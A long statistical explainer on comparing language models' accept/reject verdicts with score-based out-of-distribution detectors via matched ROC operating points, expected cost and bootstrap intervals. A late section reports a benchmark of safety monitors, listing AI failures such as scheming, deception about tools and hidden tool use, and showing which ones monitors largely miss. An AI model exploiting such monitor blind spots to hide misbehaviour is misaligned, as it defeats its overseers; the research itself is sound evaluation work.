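On a plot, the comparison depends only on whether the model's point lies above or below the detector's ROC curve. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* that for any point below the curve, a stretch of the curve performs better. In the worked example, that stretch runs from a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 22% to a TPR of about 88.5% and an FPR of 30%. Every threshold in between gives a higher TPR and a lower FPR than the model. A user could take the improvement entirely as fewer false positives, entirely as more accepted ID papers, or as some of each.

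A point above the curve is weaker evidence for the model, because it only shows that no threshold of the detector matches or beats the model on both TPR and FPR. Another threshold may still suit the user better, particularly if the user needs a TPR of 95% and the model only reaches 85%.

A higher FPR at the matched TPR doesn't show that the language model would do worse than the detector at every TPR, either. Suppose the model's provider starts returning token probabilities, and a score based on them has an FPR of 30% at a TPR of 85% and 40% at a TPR of 95%. The model would still do worse than the detector at 85%, but it would do better at 95%, where the detector's FPR is 45%. The 2,000 verdicts could not have ruled this out. ROC curves often cross in this way, and *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* notes that choosing between two such curves requires a subjective criterion.

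The same limit applies to comparisons between language models. Suppose a second model has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 12%, and the detector's FPR at that TPR is 10%. At matched TPRs, the second model's FPR is 2 points higher than the detector's, and the first model's is 8 points higher. The smaller gap doesn't mean the second model is better, because gaps tend to shrink at low TPRs, where all the FPRs are small. The researcher could rank the two models without a further assumption only if one had both the higher TPR and the lower FPR.

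Matching is also fragile near the ends of the curve. For a model that accepts 998 of 1,000 ID papers, the matching threshold is the third-lowest ID score, so three badly labelled papers could determine the detector's FPR, much as the toy chimpanzee and a few similar images raised GPT-4o's FPR95 with ReGuide.

A verdict can lie below the ROC curve of the model's own score. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* shows this for a doctor who knows the correct probability of illness but uses different cutoffs for different patients. A language model's effective cutoff can also vary, because it depends on how many of the listed topics a paper fits, as with the learning-theory paper in the Cora example. A loss at the matched TPR may therefore come partly from how the model chooses its answer, which can make its verdicts worse than its underlying probabilities.

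### Putting a price on the errors

None of these comparisons considers what the errors cost. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends the expected cost, which applies to verdicts just as well as to scores. If a share π of all inputs is ID, rejecting an ID input costs c_R and accepting an OOD input costs c_A, the expected cost per input is

$$\text{EC} = c_R\,\pi\,(1 - \text{TPR}) + c_A\,(1 - \pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

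The share π should describe the inputs the system will meet in use, which may be very different from the test set. The two rates come from the test, so there is no need to resample the data. Ferrer also divides the cost by that of the better of two trivial systems, one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything:

$$\text{normalised EC} = \frac{\text{EC}}{\min\big(c_R\,\pi,\; c_A\,(1 - \pi)\big)}$$

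A value above 1 means the user would do better to ignore the detector. The table gives this value for the worked example, assuming 90% of incoming papers are ID.

| Cost of accepting an OOD paper, relative to rejecting an ID paper | Language model | Detector at 85% TPR | Detector at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.90 |
| 5 times as high | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 10 times as high | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

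If the two errors are equally bad, using the language model is worse than having no detector. It rejects 15% of the ID papers, which are by far the most common, to stop a small number of OOD papers. The score-based detector has the same problem at a TPR of 85%, but a lower threshold makes it worth using.

The detector at the matched TPR does better than the model in every row, and would do so however the two kinds of error are weighted and whatever the share of OOD papers. This is because both reject the same number of ID papers, but the detector accepts fewer OOD papers. That is a strong argument for matching TPRs in OOD detection, where hardly anybody knows how to weight the errors or how common OOD inputs will be. At unmatched thresholds, which one does better depends on both. The model beats the detector at a TPR of 95% only if accepting an OOD paper is weighted more than six times as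 heavily as rejecting an ID paper.

If a user knows the costs, expected cost is the better measure, because it compares the model with the score-based detector at the threshold the user would choose. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) gives an invented example of two classifiers that sort electronic components into long-lasting and short-lived. The first is right 75% of the time and the second 62%, and the first scores better on six of seven common measures. But putting a short-lived component in a device that needs a long-lasting one costs $335, far more than the opposite mistake. The first classifier makes this error with 18% of the components and the second with 15%. Counting all gains and losses, the factory loses $3.50 per component with the first classifier and earns $3.50 with the second.

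Dyrland and colleagues conclude that balanced accuracy is never an optimal measure for any problem, while Ferrer shows that it corresponds to an expected cost that weights errors on a class more heavily the rarer the class is. These claims are compatible because balanced accuracy ranks systems on one test set as some set of weights would, but those weights change whenever the class frequencies do. The actual harm from an error need not change with them. For example, letting in a paper about string quartets does the same damage whether such papers are common or rare.

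*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) goes further and finds no coherent use for ROC curves in choosing treatments. A doctor needs to know how likely a patient is to be ill given the test result, whereas the TPR and FPR describe how likely a result is given that the patient is or isn't ill. This is a fair objection to using the two rates alone. If 90% of papers are ID, about 96% of those the language model accepts are ID, but if half are, only 74% are. A user who knows how common ID papers are can use Bayes' theorem to convert the rates into the probabilities they need.

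### Doctors' verdicts against an algorithm's curve

Medical researchers have been making this kind of comparison for years. A radiologist decides yes or no on whether to recall a patient for more tests, while an algorithm gives the same scan a score. Cancer is the positive class here, so the TPR is the share of cancers found.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, compared a commercial algorithm with 1,258 readers from the British screening programme. The test covered 318 breasts with cancer and 882 without. The average reader found 87.5% of the cancers. The researchers raised the algorithm's threshold from the recommended 10 to 10.5, on a scale of 0 to 100, to match that rate. They then lowered it to 4.5 to match the readers' false positive rate. The algorithm's maker funded the work but, according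 to the paper, played no part in producing it.

PANORAMA, an international study of pancreatic cancer detection on CT scans, compared radiologists with an algorithm at more than one matched operating point. The radiologists had several operating points because they rated each scan on a scale. The original report is *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025), but the figures below come from OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study*.

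| Study | Rate held equal | Error compared | Algorithm | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | TPR of 87.5% | False positives | 107 | 184 |
| Taib and colleagues | FPR of 20.8% | Missed cancers | 25 | 40 |
| PANORAMA | TPR of 96.1% | False positives | 85 | 138 |
| PANORAMA | TPR of 85.6% | False positives | 48 | 65 |
| PANORAMA | FPR of 26.2% | Missed cancers | 13 | 21 |

The algorithms do better in every row, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the comparison is matched. In the breast study, the difference in false positives was highly significant (p < 0.001), while the difference in missed cancers just missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.051). In PANORAMA, the algorithm produced 53 fewer false positives at the higher TPR but only 17 fewer at the lower one. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could therefore give a rather different impression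 depending on which it chose. A language model's verdicts give a single TPR, which depends on the prompt, so the comparison has to be made at that TPR.

Feng and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a doctor's position below the curve. In their data from free pre-pregnancy checkups in China, doctors judged which pregnancies were at risk. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the FPR averaged 23.6% with a standard deviation of 23.0 points. Some called almost every patient high-risk and others almost none. A doctor's point depends on both skill and readiness to call a pregnancy high-risk, and the two can't be separated from one point. The same is true of a language model, because how readily it flags an input depends partly on words such as "clearly" in the prompt.

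They therefore compared each doctor with the algorithm individually, allowing for the uncertainty in the doctor's rates. The algorithm had a modest AUROC of just over 0.68, but it outperformed 46.1% of the doctors at their 95% standard of evidence. On separate data, replacing those doctors' judgements with the algorithm's raised the overall TPR by 46.6% and lowered the FPR by 10.1%.

### Why averaging several points misleads

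Most medical studies average the readers' TPRs, average their FPRs, and plot the result as one point instead of comparing readers individually. This is a mistake if the aim is to show how good a typical reader is, because the average can fall below the algorithm's curve even when every reader is on it.

Suppose the detector in the worked example also has an FPR of 5% at a TPR of 60%, and two prompts for the same language model land exactly on the detector's curve. A strict prompt gives a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5%, and a lenient one gives 95% and 45%. Each ties with the detector when compared at the same TPR. Averaging the two prompts' results gives a TPR of 77.5% and an FPR of 25%, which is worse on both counts than the detector's 85% and 22%.

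The cause is the shape of the curve. A good ROC curve is concave, meaning that it rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a straight line between two of its points runs below it. The average of the two points lies on that line. If the curve is the function g, this is Jensen's inequality:

$$\text{average of } g(\text{FPR}_j) \;\le\; g(\text{average of } \text{FPR}_j)$$

The left side is the readers' average TPR, and the right side is the algorithm's TPR at the readers' average FPR. The gap grows as the readers differ more in caution.

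*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) cites a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing doctors with AI used averages of this kind. The paper reanalyses several well-known studies, mostly by estimating each doctor's position by eye from the published plots. In a study of skin cancer, the average of 22 dermatologists lay below the algorithm's curve, but only four of them did worse than that average after accounting for the curved pattern of their results. The paper fits a summary ROC curve, a standard method for combining studies of a medical test, through all 22 points. The area under this curve is 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the algorithm, which reverses the apparent result.

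Averaging mattered less in a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays, where the average was close to the summary curve. The problem there was that the study had only four radiologists. Their area under the curve was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.83. The algorithm's area was 0.77, which is inside that interval, so the claim that it did significantly better looks doubtful.

The breast-screening comparison has the same weakness, because Taib and colleagues built their average reader by averaging the two rates separately within each set of scans. Some of the 77 extra false positives may therefore come from the averaging.

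Even so, the averaged point gives the overall TPR and FPR of a hospital that assigns each scan to one of its readers at random. Differences in how cautious the readers are harm patients, and an algorithm with one fixed threshold would avoid that harm. But the hospital could also avoid it by getting its readers to agree on a standard, so the harm isn't evidence that they are bad at reading scans.

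A summary curve needs several readers and assumes that their points follow a common pattern. This assumption is questionable for a language model, since different prompts may change which papers it accepts as well as how many. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) takes the simpler approach of using one radiologist whose AUROC was close to the median of twelve. For language models, it is simplest to match the detector to each prompt and each data split separately, then average the differences in FPR. In the example with two prompts, both differences are zero, so their average is also zero.

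## Published comparisons of language models with score-based detectors

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with their own score-based detector, TNT-OOD, at the same TPRs as the language models. TNT-OOD had the lower FPR in all four comparisons. The published comparison consists of only these four pairs of FPRs, and readers have to work out some relevant details from other figures in the paper. Most other recent studies that use language models to find OOD texts in linked collections measure something else, usually the performance of a detector trained with the language model's help.

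### How TNT-OOD works

TNT-OOD is for linked texts, such as papers that cite each other. It trains on ID examples and their class labels, so it isn't zero-shot. A small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters turns each text into a vector of 384 numbers. A graph neural network updates each text's vector using its neighbours' vectors, producing a second vector that reflects the text's place among the links.

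The detector then combines the two sources. An attention step adds information from the neighbours' texts, giving some neighbours more weight than others. Another small network uses the result to generate a separate set of weights for each text, which transform the text's original vector. Training teaches the detector to classify the ID texts correctly and to make each transformed text vector agree with the vector that reflects its links. The detector learns this agreement from ID texts only, so the agreement should be weaker for OOD texts.

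The score uses both the classifier's energy E(x), defined as before, and the agreement a(x):

$$s^{(0)}(x) = E(x) - T\,a(x)$$

Here T sets how much the agreement counts, and a higher score means "more likely OOD". TNT-OOD then smooths the scores along the links three times. If N(x) is the set of x's neighbours, each step is

$$s^{(k)}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\,s^{(k-1)}(x) + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{|N(x)|} \sum_{y \in N(x)} s^{(k-1)}(y)$$

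A paper with a score of 2 whose neighbours average 6 therefore moves to 4 in one step. Since papers mostly cite others on the same topic, this averaging tends to correct isolated mistakes. The language models saw only the text and the class names, so they did not have the same information as the score-based detectors.

The comparison covers label shift on two collections, Cora and WikiCS. Three of Cora's seven topics are withheld. WikiCS holds 11,701 Wikipedia articles on computer science, connected by hyperlinks and divided into ten categories. Wang and colleagues withhold five of these categories in one split and four in each of the other two splits.

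### FPRs at the language models' operating points

| Collection | Language model | Its FPR | TNT-OOD's FPR at the same TPR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GPT-4o mini | 34.89% | 25.29% | 9.60 |
| Cora | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.58% | 17.30% | 11.28 |
| WikiCS | GPT-4o mini | 51.28% | 30.43% | 20.85 |
| WikiCS | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.33% | 24.41% | 9.92 |

The language models accepted about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many OOD texts as TNT-OOD did. GPT-4o mini did especially badly on WikiCS, where it accepted more than half of the OOD articles.

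These results omit the TPRs at which the comparison was made, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-4o mini accepted 97% of the ID papers on Cora or 70%. They also omit the class split and error bars, even though the paper's main results for TNT-OOD are averages of three training runs with standard deviations. They don't include any other detector at the same TPRs.

The figures probably don't come from one run on one complete split. The three Cora splits have 941, 1,296 and 1,587 OOD papers, and no whole number of accepted papers gives an FPR that rounds to 34.89% or 28.58% on any of them. On the split with 1,296, for example, an FPR of 34.89% would mean accepting 452.2 papers. Each figure may be an average over splits or repeated runs, or some papers may be missing from the count.

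### What the figures reveal about the missing TPRs

On Cora, TNT-OOD's FPR was 17.30% at Gemini's TPR and 25.29% at GPT-4o mini's. The lower FPR requires a stricter threshold, which can't accept more ID papers, so Gemini probably accepted fewer ID papers than GPT-4o mini did. The same reasoning applies to WikiCS, where the two FPRs were 24.41% and 30.43%. This inference assumes that both comparisons used the same trained copy of TNT-OOD and the same test data. If the figures are averages over splits, the inference holds for at least one split but not necessarily for all of them.

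Gemini's lower FPR alone does not show that it separates ID from OOD texts better, because it may reject more texts of both kinds. On Cora, Gemini's FPR was 6.3 points lower than GPT-4o mini's. Changing only the threshold of TNT-OOD to move between the same two TPRs lowered its FPR by 8.0 points.

On WikiCS, the evidence for Gemini is slightly better. Randomly rejecting a third of the articles that GPT-4o mini accepts would match Gemini's FPR of 34.33%, but it would also cut GPT-4o mini's TPR by a third. If TNT-OOD's ROC curve is concave, Gemini's TPR is higher than that, because a stricter threshold on a concave curve reduces the TPR by no larger a proportion than the FPR. When TNT-OOD was matched to Gemini's TPR instead of GPT-4o mini's, its FPR fell by only 20%, from 30.43% to 24.41%. Gemini's TPR would therefore be at least 80% of GPT-4o mini's, compared with 67% under random rejection.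 Beating random rejection is a weak test, and on Cora the same calculation doesn't show that Gemini passes it.

If TNT-OOD's FPR at a language model's TPR is below the detector's FPR95, that TPR must be below 95%. The table gives TNT-OOD's FPR95 for each split, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Collection | Withheld classes | Type in the list of splits | Type in the results | TNT-OOD's FPR95 |
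|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0, 1, 2 | Random | Random | 22.20% ± 4.39 |
| Cora | 1, 3, 4 | Similar | Dissimilar | 20.58% ± 1.40 |
| Cora | 2, 5, 6 | Dissimilar | Similar | 46.40% ± 2.75 |
| WikiCS | 1, 3, 4, 5, 8 | Random | Random | 60.59% ± 7.78 |
| WikiCS | 0, 1, 8, 9 | Similar | Dissimilar | 42.66% ± 0.77 |
| WikiCS | 2, 3, 4, 6 | Dissimilar | Similar | 33.63% ± 7.82 |

At Gemini's TPR, TNT-OOD's FPR was below its average FPR95 on every split of both collections, so Gemini probably accepted fewer than 95% of the ID texts. GPT-4o mini probably did too on WikiCS. On Cora, GPT-4o mini's TPR could be above or below 95%, because TNT-OOD's FPR at that TPR, 25.29%, is above its FPR95 on the first two splits and below it on the third.

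The range is hard to narrow much further because it depends on which split Gemini's Cora figures came from. Assuming a concave curve, the TPR would be between about 80% and 95% for the split with an FPR95 of 20.58%, but could be as low as 35% for the split with an FPR95 of 46.40%.

The WikiCS results also show why the TPRs had to be matched. Gemini's FPR of 34.33% is lower than TNT-OOD's FPR95 on two of the three splits and almost equal to it on the third, although TNT-OOD did almost 10 points better at the same TPR.

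### Which splits are difficult

The labels "similar" and "dissimilar" are swapped between the paper's list of splits and its results. In a similar split, the withheld classes resemble the ID classes, which should make detection harder. A language model chose the classes for these splits from their names and descriptions. This model was Claude according to the main text, but GPT-4o according to the appendix.

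The results don't show which set of labels is right, because each set fits only one of the two datasets. With the labels used in the results, the similar split is harder on Cora, as expected, with an FPR95 of 46.40% against 20.58% for the dissimilar split, but it is easier on WikiCS. The labels in the list give the expected order on WikiCS but not on Cora. On WikiCS, the random split is harder for TNT-OOD than either of the others. It is safest to refer to a split by its class numbers, and its theme seems to be a poor guide to its difficulty.

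The difficulty of the split matters a good deal for the comparison. TNT-OOD's FPR95 on Cora more than doubles from the easiest split to the hardest, rising by about 26 points, while most differences between TNT-OOD and the language models are around 10 points. A language model might come closer to TNT-OOD on one split and fall further behind on another, and a single figure for each collection doesn't show this.

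### Whether the language models lose to simpler detectors

On most collections, TNT-OOD was the best detector that Wang and colleagues tested, so doing worse than it does not show that the language models are weak detectors. It would be useful to know whether they also do worse than a basic method such as the maximum softmax probability. The published FPR95s allow only a partial answer, because a detector's FPR95 is an upper limit on its FPR at any lower TPR.

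On WikiCS, the score-based detectors' FPR95 values are low enough to suggest that GPT-4o mini did worse. GNNSafe, an earlier detector that spreads energy scores along the links without TNT-OOD's additional training, had an FPR95 of 43.46% with classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 withheld and 38.08% with classes 2, 3, 4 and 6 withheld. GPT-4o mini's TPR was probably below 95%, and at that lower TPR, GNNSafe's FPR would be no higher than these figures. If GPT-4o mini's FPR on these splits was close to the published 51.28%, GNNSafe would have done better than it too.

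Gemini's results are less clear. On Cora, the FPR95 was between 44.39% and 66.15% for the maximum softmax probability and between 36.03% and 57.39% for GNNSafe. All of these are above Gemini's FPR of 28.58%, but they were measured at a TPR of 95%, which Gemini probably didn't reach. Either detector could have a higher or lower FPR than Gemini at Gemini's TPR. The comparison with TNT-OOD therefore doesn't show that a prompted language model is worse than score-based detectors in general. Running the other detectors at the same thresholds would have taken almost no extra computation, because their scores were already available.

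### Language models as labellers for graph detectors

Other researchers use the language model's predictions as training data or as a filter. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection with LLMs*, use them to reduce the labelling people have to do. Their method, LLM-GOOD, is for a large collection of linked, unlabelled texts, many of which fall outside the classes of interest (the ID classes). Paying people to label these out-of-distribution texts would be a waste, since they can't be used to train a classifier of the ID classes.

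The prompt lists the ID categories, and the model answers with the one a text belongs to, or "none" if no category fits. This gives a hard decision without a score, much like the Cora prompt. To save money, LLM-GOOD queries the model on only a small random sample of the texts. It then trains a small graph neural network on the answers, with "none" as an extra class, and uses that network to discard probable OOD texts from the rest of the collection. People label the most informative of the remaining texts, and a second network trained on those labels provides the scores for the final OOD detection.

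In this arrangement, if the language model accepts an OOD text, a person may later notice the mistake, so only one label is wasted. If it rejects an ID text, probably nobody will look at that text again. Suppose half of the unlabelled texts are ID and the filter has a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 30%, as in the earlier worked example. About 74% of the texts that pass are ID, so 100 labels would include about 74 useful ones, compared with 50 if people labelled texts at random. A detector with an FPR of 30% would be poor on its own, but it is quite useful here.

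Xu and colleagues say that a language model could also do the detection directly, but that this would make inference very slow. They also warn that training only on the language model's labels limits how good the final classifier can be. Both are reasons to use the language model as an assistant during training. The finished detector's score then reflects the whole procedure, so a more accurate labeller with a worse network could produce the same score as a less accurate labeller with a better network.

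*Both Topology and Text Matter* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods that use a language model to supply examples of OOD texts. LLMGuard gives the model only the names of the ID classes and asks it to invent OOD classes and write texts for them. The invented classes don't overlap with the ID ones, but they may look nothing like the OOD texts in the collection. GLIP-OOD and GOE-LLM pick unlabelled texts at random and ask the language model to label them. This produces realistic examples, but some will be ID texts mislabelled as OOD.

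Zhu and colleagues try to avoid both problems with a method called LG-Plug. It groups similar texts into clusters and selects the texts nearest each cluster's centre. Working in small batches, the language model assigns each of these texts to a category on a running list. The list starts with the ID classes, and the model can add categories to it. LG-Plug stops querying the model when a whole batch gets the same category or after a fixed number of rounds. If none of the most common categories in a cluster is an ID class, LG-Plug uses the texts in those categories as OOD examples.

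These examples then help to train an existing detector. If s(x) is its score, with higher values meaning "more likely OOD", LG-Plug adds the following penalty to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \underset{x \in \text{ID}}{\text{mean}}\,\big[\max(0,\, s(x) - \Delta_1)\big]^2 + \underset{x \in \text{OOD examples}}{\text{mean}}\,\big[\max(0,\, \Delta_2 - s(x))\big]^2$$

The penalty is zero when every ID text scores at or below Δ₁ and every OOD example scores at or above Δ₂. The finished detector gives each text a score, so AUROC and FPR95 are easy to calculate.

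| Detector | Role of the language model | Cora FPR95 | Cora AUROC | WikiCS FPR95 | WikiCS AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe | None | 50.47% | 89.80% | 53.51% | 86.20% |
| GRASP | None | 32.82% | 93.96% | 20.32% | 93.53% |
| LLMGuard | Invents OOD texts | 42.36% | 89.66% | 46.42% | 86.20% |
| GLIP-OOD | Labels random texts | 48.32% | 90.60% | 55.38% | 84.10% |
| GOE-LLM | Labels random texts | 47.28% | 89.44% | 58.30% | 78.42% |
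| LG-Plug with GNNSafe | Labels clustered texts | 23.60% | 95.24% | 15.56% | 94.31% |
| LG-Plug with GRASP | Labels clustered texts | 17.11% | 95.87% | 8.32% | 97.33% |

GRASP, which adds links to the graph before spreading the scores, uses no language model. Zhu and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms LLMGuard, GLIP-OOD and GOE-LLM. Its AUROC was higher than theirs on all six collections, but LLMGuard had a slightly lower FPR95 on two of them, CiteSeer (63.80% against 64.62%) and a set of history books (41.25% against 43.03%). Using a language model therefore does not guarantee a better detector, but LG-Plug's results suggest that a language model's labels can help a lot when the method filters them.

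There is some indirect evidence that the unfiltered labels are noisy. Removing the filtering step inside clusters raised the FPR95 of LG-Plug with GNNSafe on Cora from 23.60% to 39.45%. This eliminated more than half of the improvement over GNNSafe alone, as it did on two of the other three collections in this test. The filter also changes which texts the language model sees, so wrong labels may not account for all of the loss. To check the quality of the OOD examples, Zhu and colleagues present word clouds, which include terms from all four withheld Cora topics. This is encouraging, but word clouds don't measure the labels' TPR or FPR.

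These FPR95s aren't comparable with TNT-OOD's. Zhu and colleagues withhold four Cora topics instead of three, and LG-Plug takes its examples from the unlabelled part of the graph, which includes the OOD texts, while TNT-OOD is trained without any OOD texts. The study also never tests the language model's own verdicts as a detector, so the figures can't show whether those verdicts are better than a detector's scores.

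### Monitors compared at a fixed false-alarm rate

Safety researchers have a similar problem with monitors, which read an AI system's conversations and flag harmful behaviour. A monitor may miss a kind of failure that was absent from its training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MOOD to measure this, described in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Since existing monitors were trained on large and mostly unknown safety datasets, the team trained its own monitors on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of that set.

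The main monitor is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to output the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues combine it with two OOD scores. One is perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds the text hard to predict. The other is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal representation of the conversation and those of safe training conversations. The combined score is

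$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce detection of familiar kinds of failure, so that the tuning doesn't use unfamiliar kinds.

The table gives the recall of monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model. Recall is the share of harmful conversations, the positive class here, that a monitor flags. Each monitor uses a threshold that flags 1% of the safe conversations that resemble its training data. If those safe conversations are instead the positive (ID) class, this is a comparison at a matched TPR of 99%, and the FPR is 100% minus the recall. The last column is for a version of the model that has had only general instruction training and rates each conversation from 0 to 100 against a written set of principles.

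| Type of failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both OOD scores | Prompted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 50.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 33.2% |
| Deception about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 10.7% |
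| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 20.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 13.8% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 18.2% |
| Average without familiar failures | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 13.6% |

The published average includes the familiar failures, which are the easiest to detect. Without them, the guard model's recall falls from 38.8% to 31.3%, and adding both OOD scores raises it to 39.2%. If in-distribution inputs are treated as the positive class, these last two recalls correspond to FPRs of 68.7% and 60.8% at a TPR of 99%. The scores improve recall greatly on jailbreaks but hardly at all on insecure code or the two kinds of deception with tools. The average recalls in the paper's appendix, 43.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 44.8% with both scores, differ from those in its main results.

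Feng and colleagues conclude that adding OOD detection helps more than using a guard model 20 times larger. This holds for the Qwen2.5 models, where the smallest guard model with both scores averaged 36.7% and the largest alone averaged 36.0%. But with Gemma 2, the smallest guard model with both scores reached 34.8%, while the largest alone reached 40.4%.

The prompted rating had 0.0% recall on every type of failure, including the familiar ones, with five of the six base models. Feng and colleagues explain that the prompted models sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings, which forced the threshold down. Tied ratings probably made this worse. A monitor is allowed to flag at most 21 of the 2,160 safe conversations in the test, so its recall is zero if 22 or more of them share the worst rating. Ties gave some image models an FPR95 of 100% in the same way.

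Recall rose when the limit on false alarms was loosened, which fits this explanation. When Gemma 2 9B instead rated its uncertainty about a conversation, its published average recall was 0.0% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 10.3% at 1% and 28.4% at 2%. A recall of zero is therefore weak evidence that the models can't tell safe conversations from harmful ones. The base models are also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. A monitor that gives only a verdict could be included in this test only if it happened to flag exactly 1% of the safe conversations. Otherwise, it would have to be compared with the other detectors at its own false-alarm rate.

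A threshold set to give a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar conversations may give a very different rate on others. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the monitors' training data. At the same threshold, the guard model flagged none of them, the version with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used for the distance, the Mahalanobis version flagged only 7.6%, with no loss of recall. This repair is easy once someone notices the problem, but a developer would have to find and check each new kind of harmless conversation in the same way.

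## Sampling error, invalid answers and prompt choice

The smallest gap that Wang and colleagues found between TNT-OOD and a language model is 9.60 points of FPR. Even a gap this large can come partly from which papers happen to be in the test set, how the researchers count unusable answers, or which prompt they pick.

### Sampling error in both rates

If a rate p comes from n independent inputs, the usual 95% confidence interval is

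$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPT-4o mini's FPR on Cora was 34.89%. If that figure came from the split with 1,296 OOD papers, its 95% confidence interval extends about 2.6 points either way.

A matched comparison has a second source of error, because the model's TPR sets the detector's threshold. In the worked example, the model accepted 850 of 1,000 ID papers, so its TPR of 85% is uncertain by about 2.2 points either way. Between TPRs of 85% and 95%, the detector's FPR rises by slightly more than two points for each point of TPR, so the uncertainty in the TPR alone can move the matched FPR by about 4.4 points either way, more than half of the 8-point gap.

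A plain binomial interval leaves out this second error because it treats the threshold as known in advance. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Dowd, Blette and colleagues, 2024) therefore warns against computing one at an estimated threshold. *Interval estimation for operating characteristic of continuous biomarkers* (Huang, Parakati and colleagues, 2023) adds that the plain interval can behave erratically even when the threshold is fixed. For a model that accepts 998 of 1,000 ID papers, the plain interval's upper end is 100.08%. The score interval, a standard alternative that the 2023 paper extends to estimated thresholds, runs from 99.3% to 99.9% for the same counts.

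The figure of 4.4 points also treats the detector's own TPR as exact, which it isn't. On the other hand, both systems classify the same ID papers, so an unusually easy sample raises both TPRs and the errors partly cancel. The size of the remaining error depends on how often the two verdicts differ. If they differ on a share v of the ID papers and a share u of the OOD papers, g is the gap in FPR, and s is the rise in the detector's FPR per point of TPR, the standard error of the gap is approximately

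$$\text{SE}(g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{u - g^2}{n_{\text{OOD}}} + \frac{s^2\,v}{n_{\text{ID}}}}$$

Suppose the two systems in the worked example disagree about 10% of the ID papers and 18% of the OOD papers. With s = 2, the standard error is 2.4 points, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 3.3 to 12.7 points. If the systems' verdicts were unrelated within each group, they would disagree far more often, and the interval would widen to 0.7 to 15.3 points.

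Most of the error here comes from the ID papers, because s² multiplies their term. Quadrupling the number of ID papers would narrow the interval from ±4.7 points to ±3.2, while quadrupling the number of OOD papers would only narrow it to ±4.1. A limited labelling budget is probably better spent on ID papers.

The same formula gives a rough error for the Cora comparison. GPT-4o mini's gap of 9.60 points is uncertain by about 6.3 points either way, assuming unrelated verdicts, a TPR of 85%, s = 2 and the split with 1,412 ID and 1,296 OOD papers. So the choice of papers probably doesn't explain the whole gap. However, the true TPR and slope are unknown, and a steeper slope would widen the interval.

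### A bootstrap that repeats the matching

With the verdicts and scores for every paper, a researcher can avoid the formula and use a paired bootstrap, which imitates new test sets by resampling the old one:

1. Draw as many ID papers as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, and do the same for the OOD papers. Each paper keeps both its verdict from the language model and its score from the detector.
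2. Compute the language model's TPR and FPR on the resampled papers.
3. Find the detector's threshold for this new TPR, and its FPR at that threshold.
4. Subtract the detector's FPR from the model's and store the gap.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored gaps form the 95% interval.

Some papers appear several times in a resample, so even a finely graded score will have ties, and step 3 needs the interpolation for tied scores.

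Finding the threshold once and reusing it in every resample would be a mistake. In a similar case, *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) reports that holding a different estimated parameter fixed during the bootstrap could produce intervals that contain the true value much less often than they should.

Standard software doesn't quite do this. The R package *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) includes a paired bootstrap test of two ROC curves at a given sensitivity or specificity. But a model that gives only verdicts has no ROC curve to enter, and fixing the sensitivity at 85% would leave out the uncertainty in the model's own TPR, so the researcher has to write a short resampling loop. Robin and colleagues advise 10,000 resamples for a fair estimate of the second significant digit, since their default of 2,000 gives only the first.

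*TriTower-m6Am*, which presents a program for predicting chemical marks on RNA, is a good example of a matched comparison with an interval. At each of six matched specificities, the program found between one and seven more of the 320 true sites than an earlier program, but the bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero in all six cases. The six results are also not independent evidence of an improvement, because they come from the same 640 samples.

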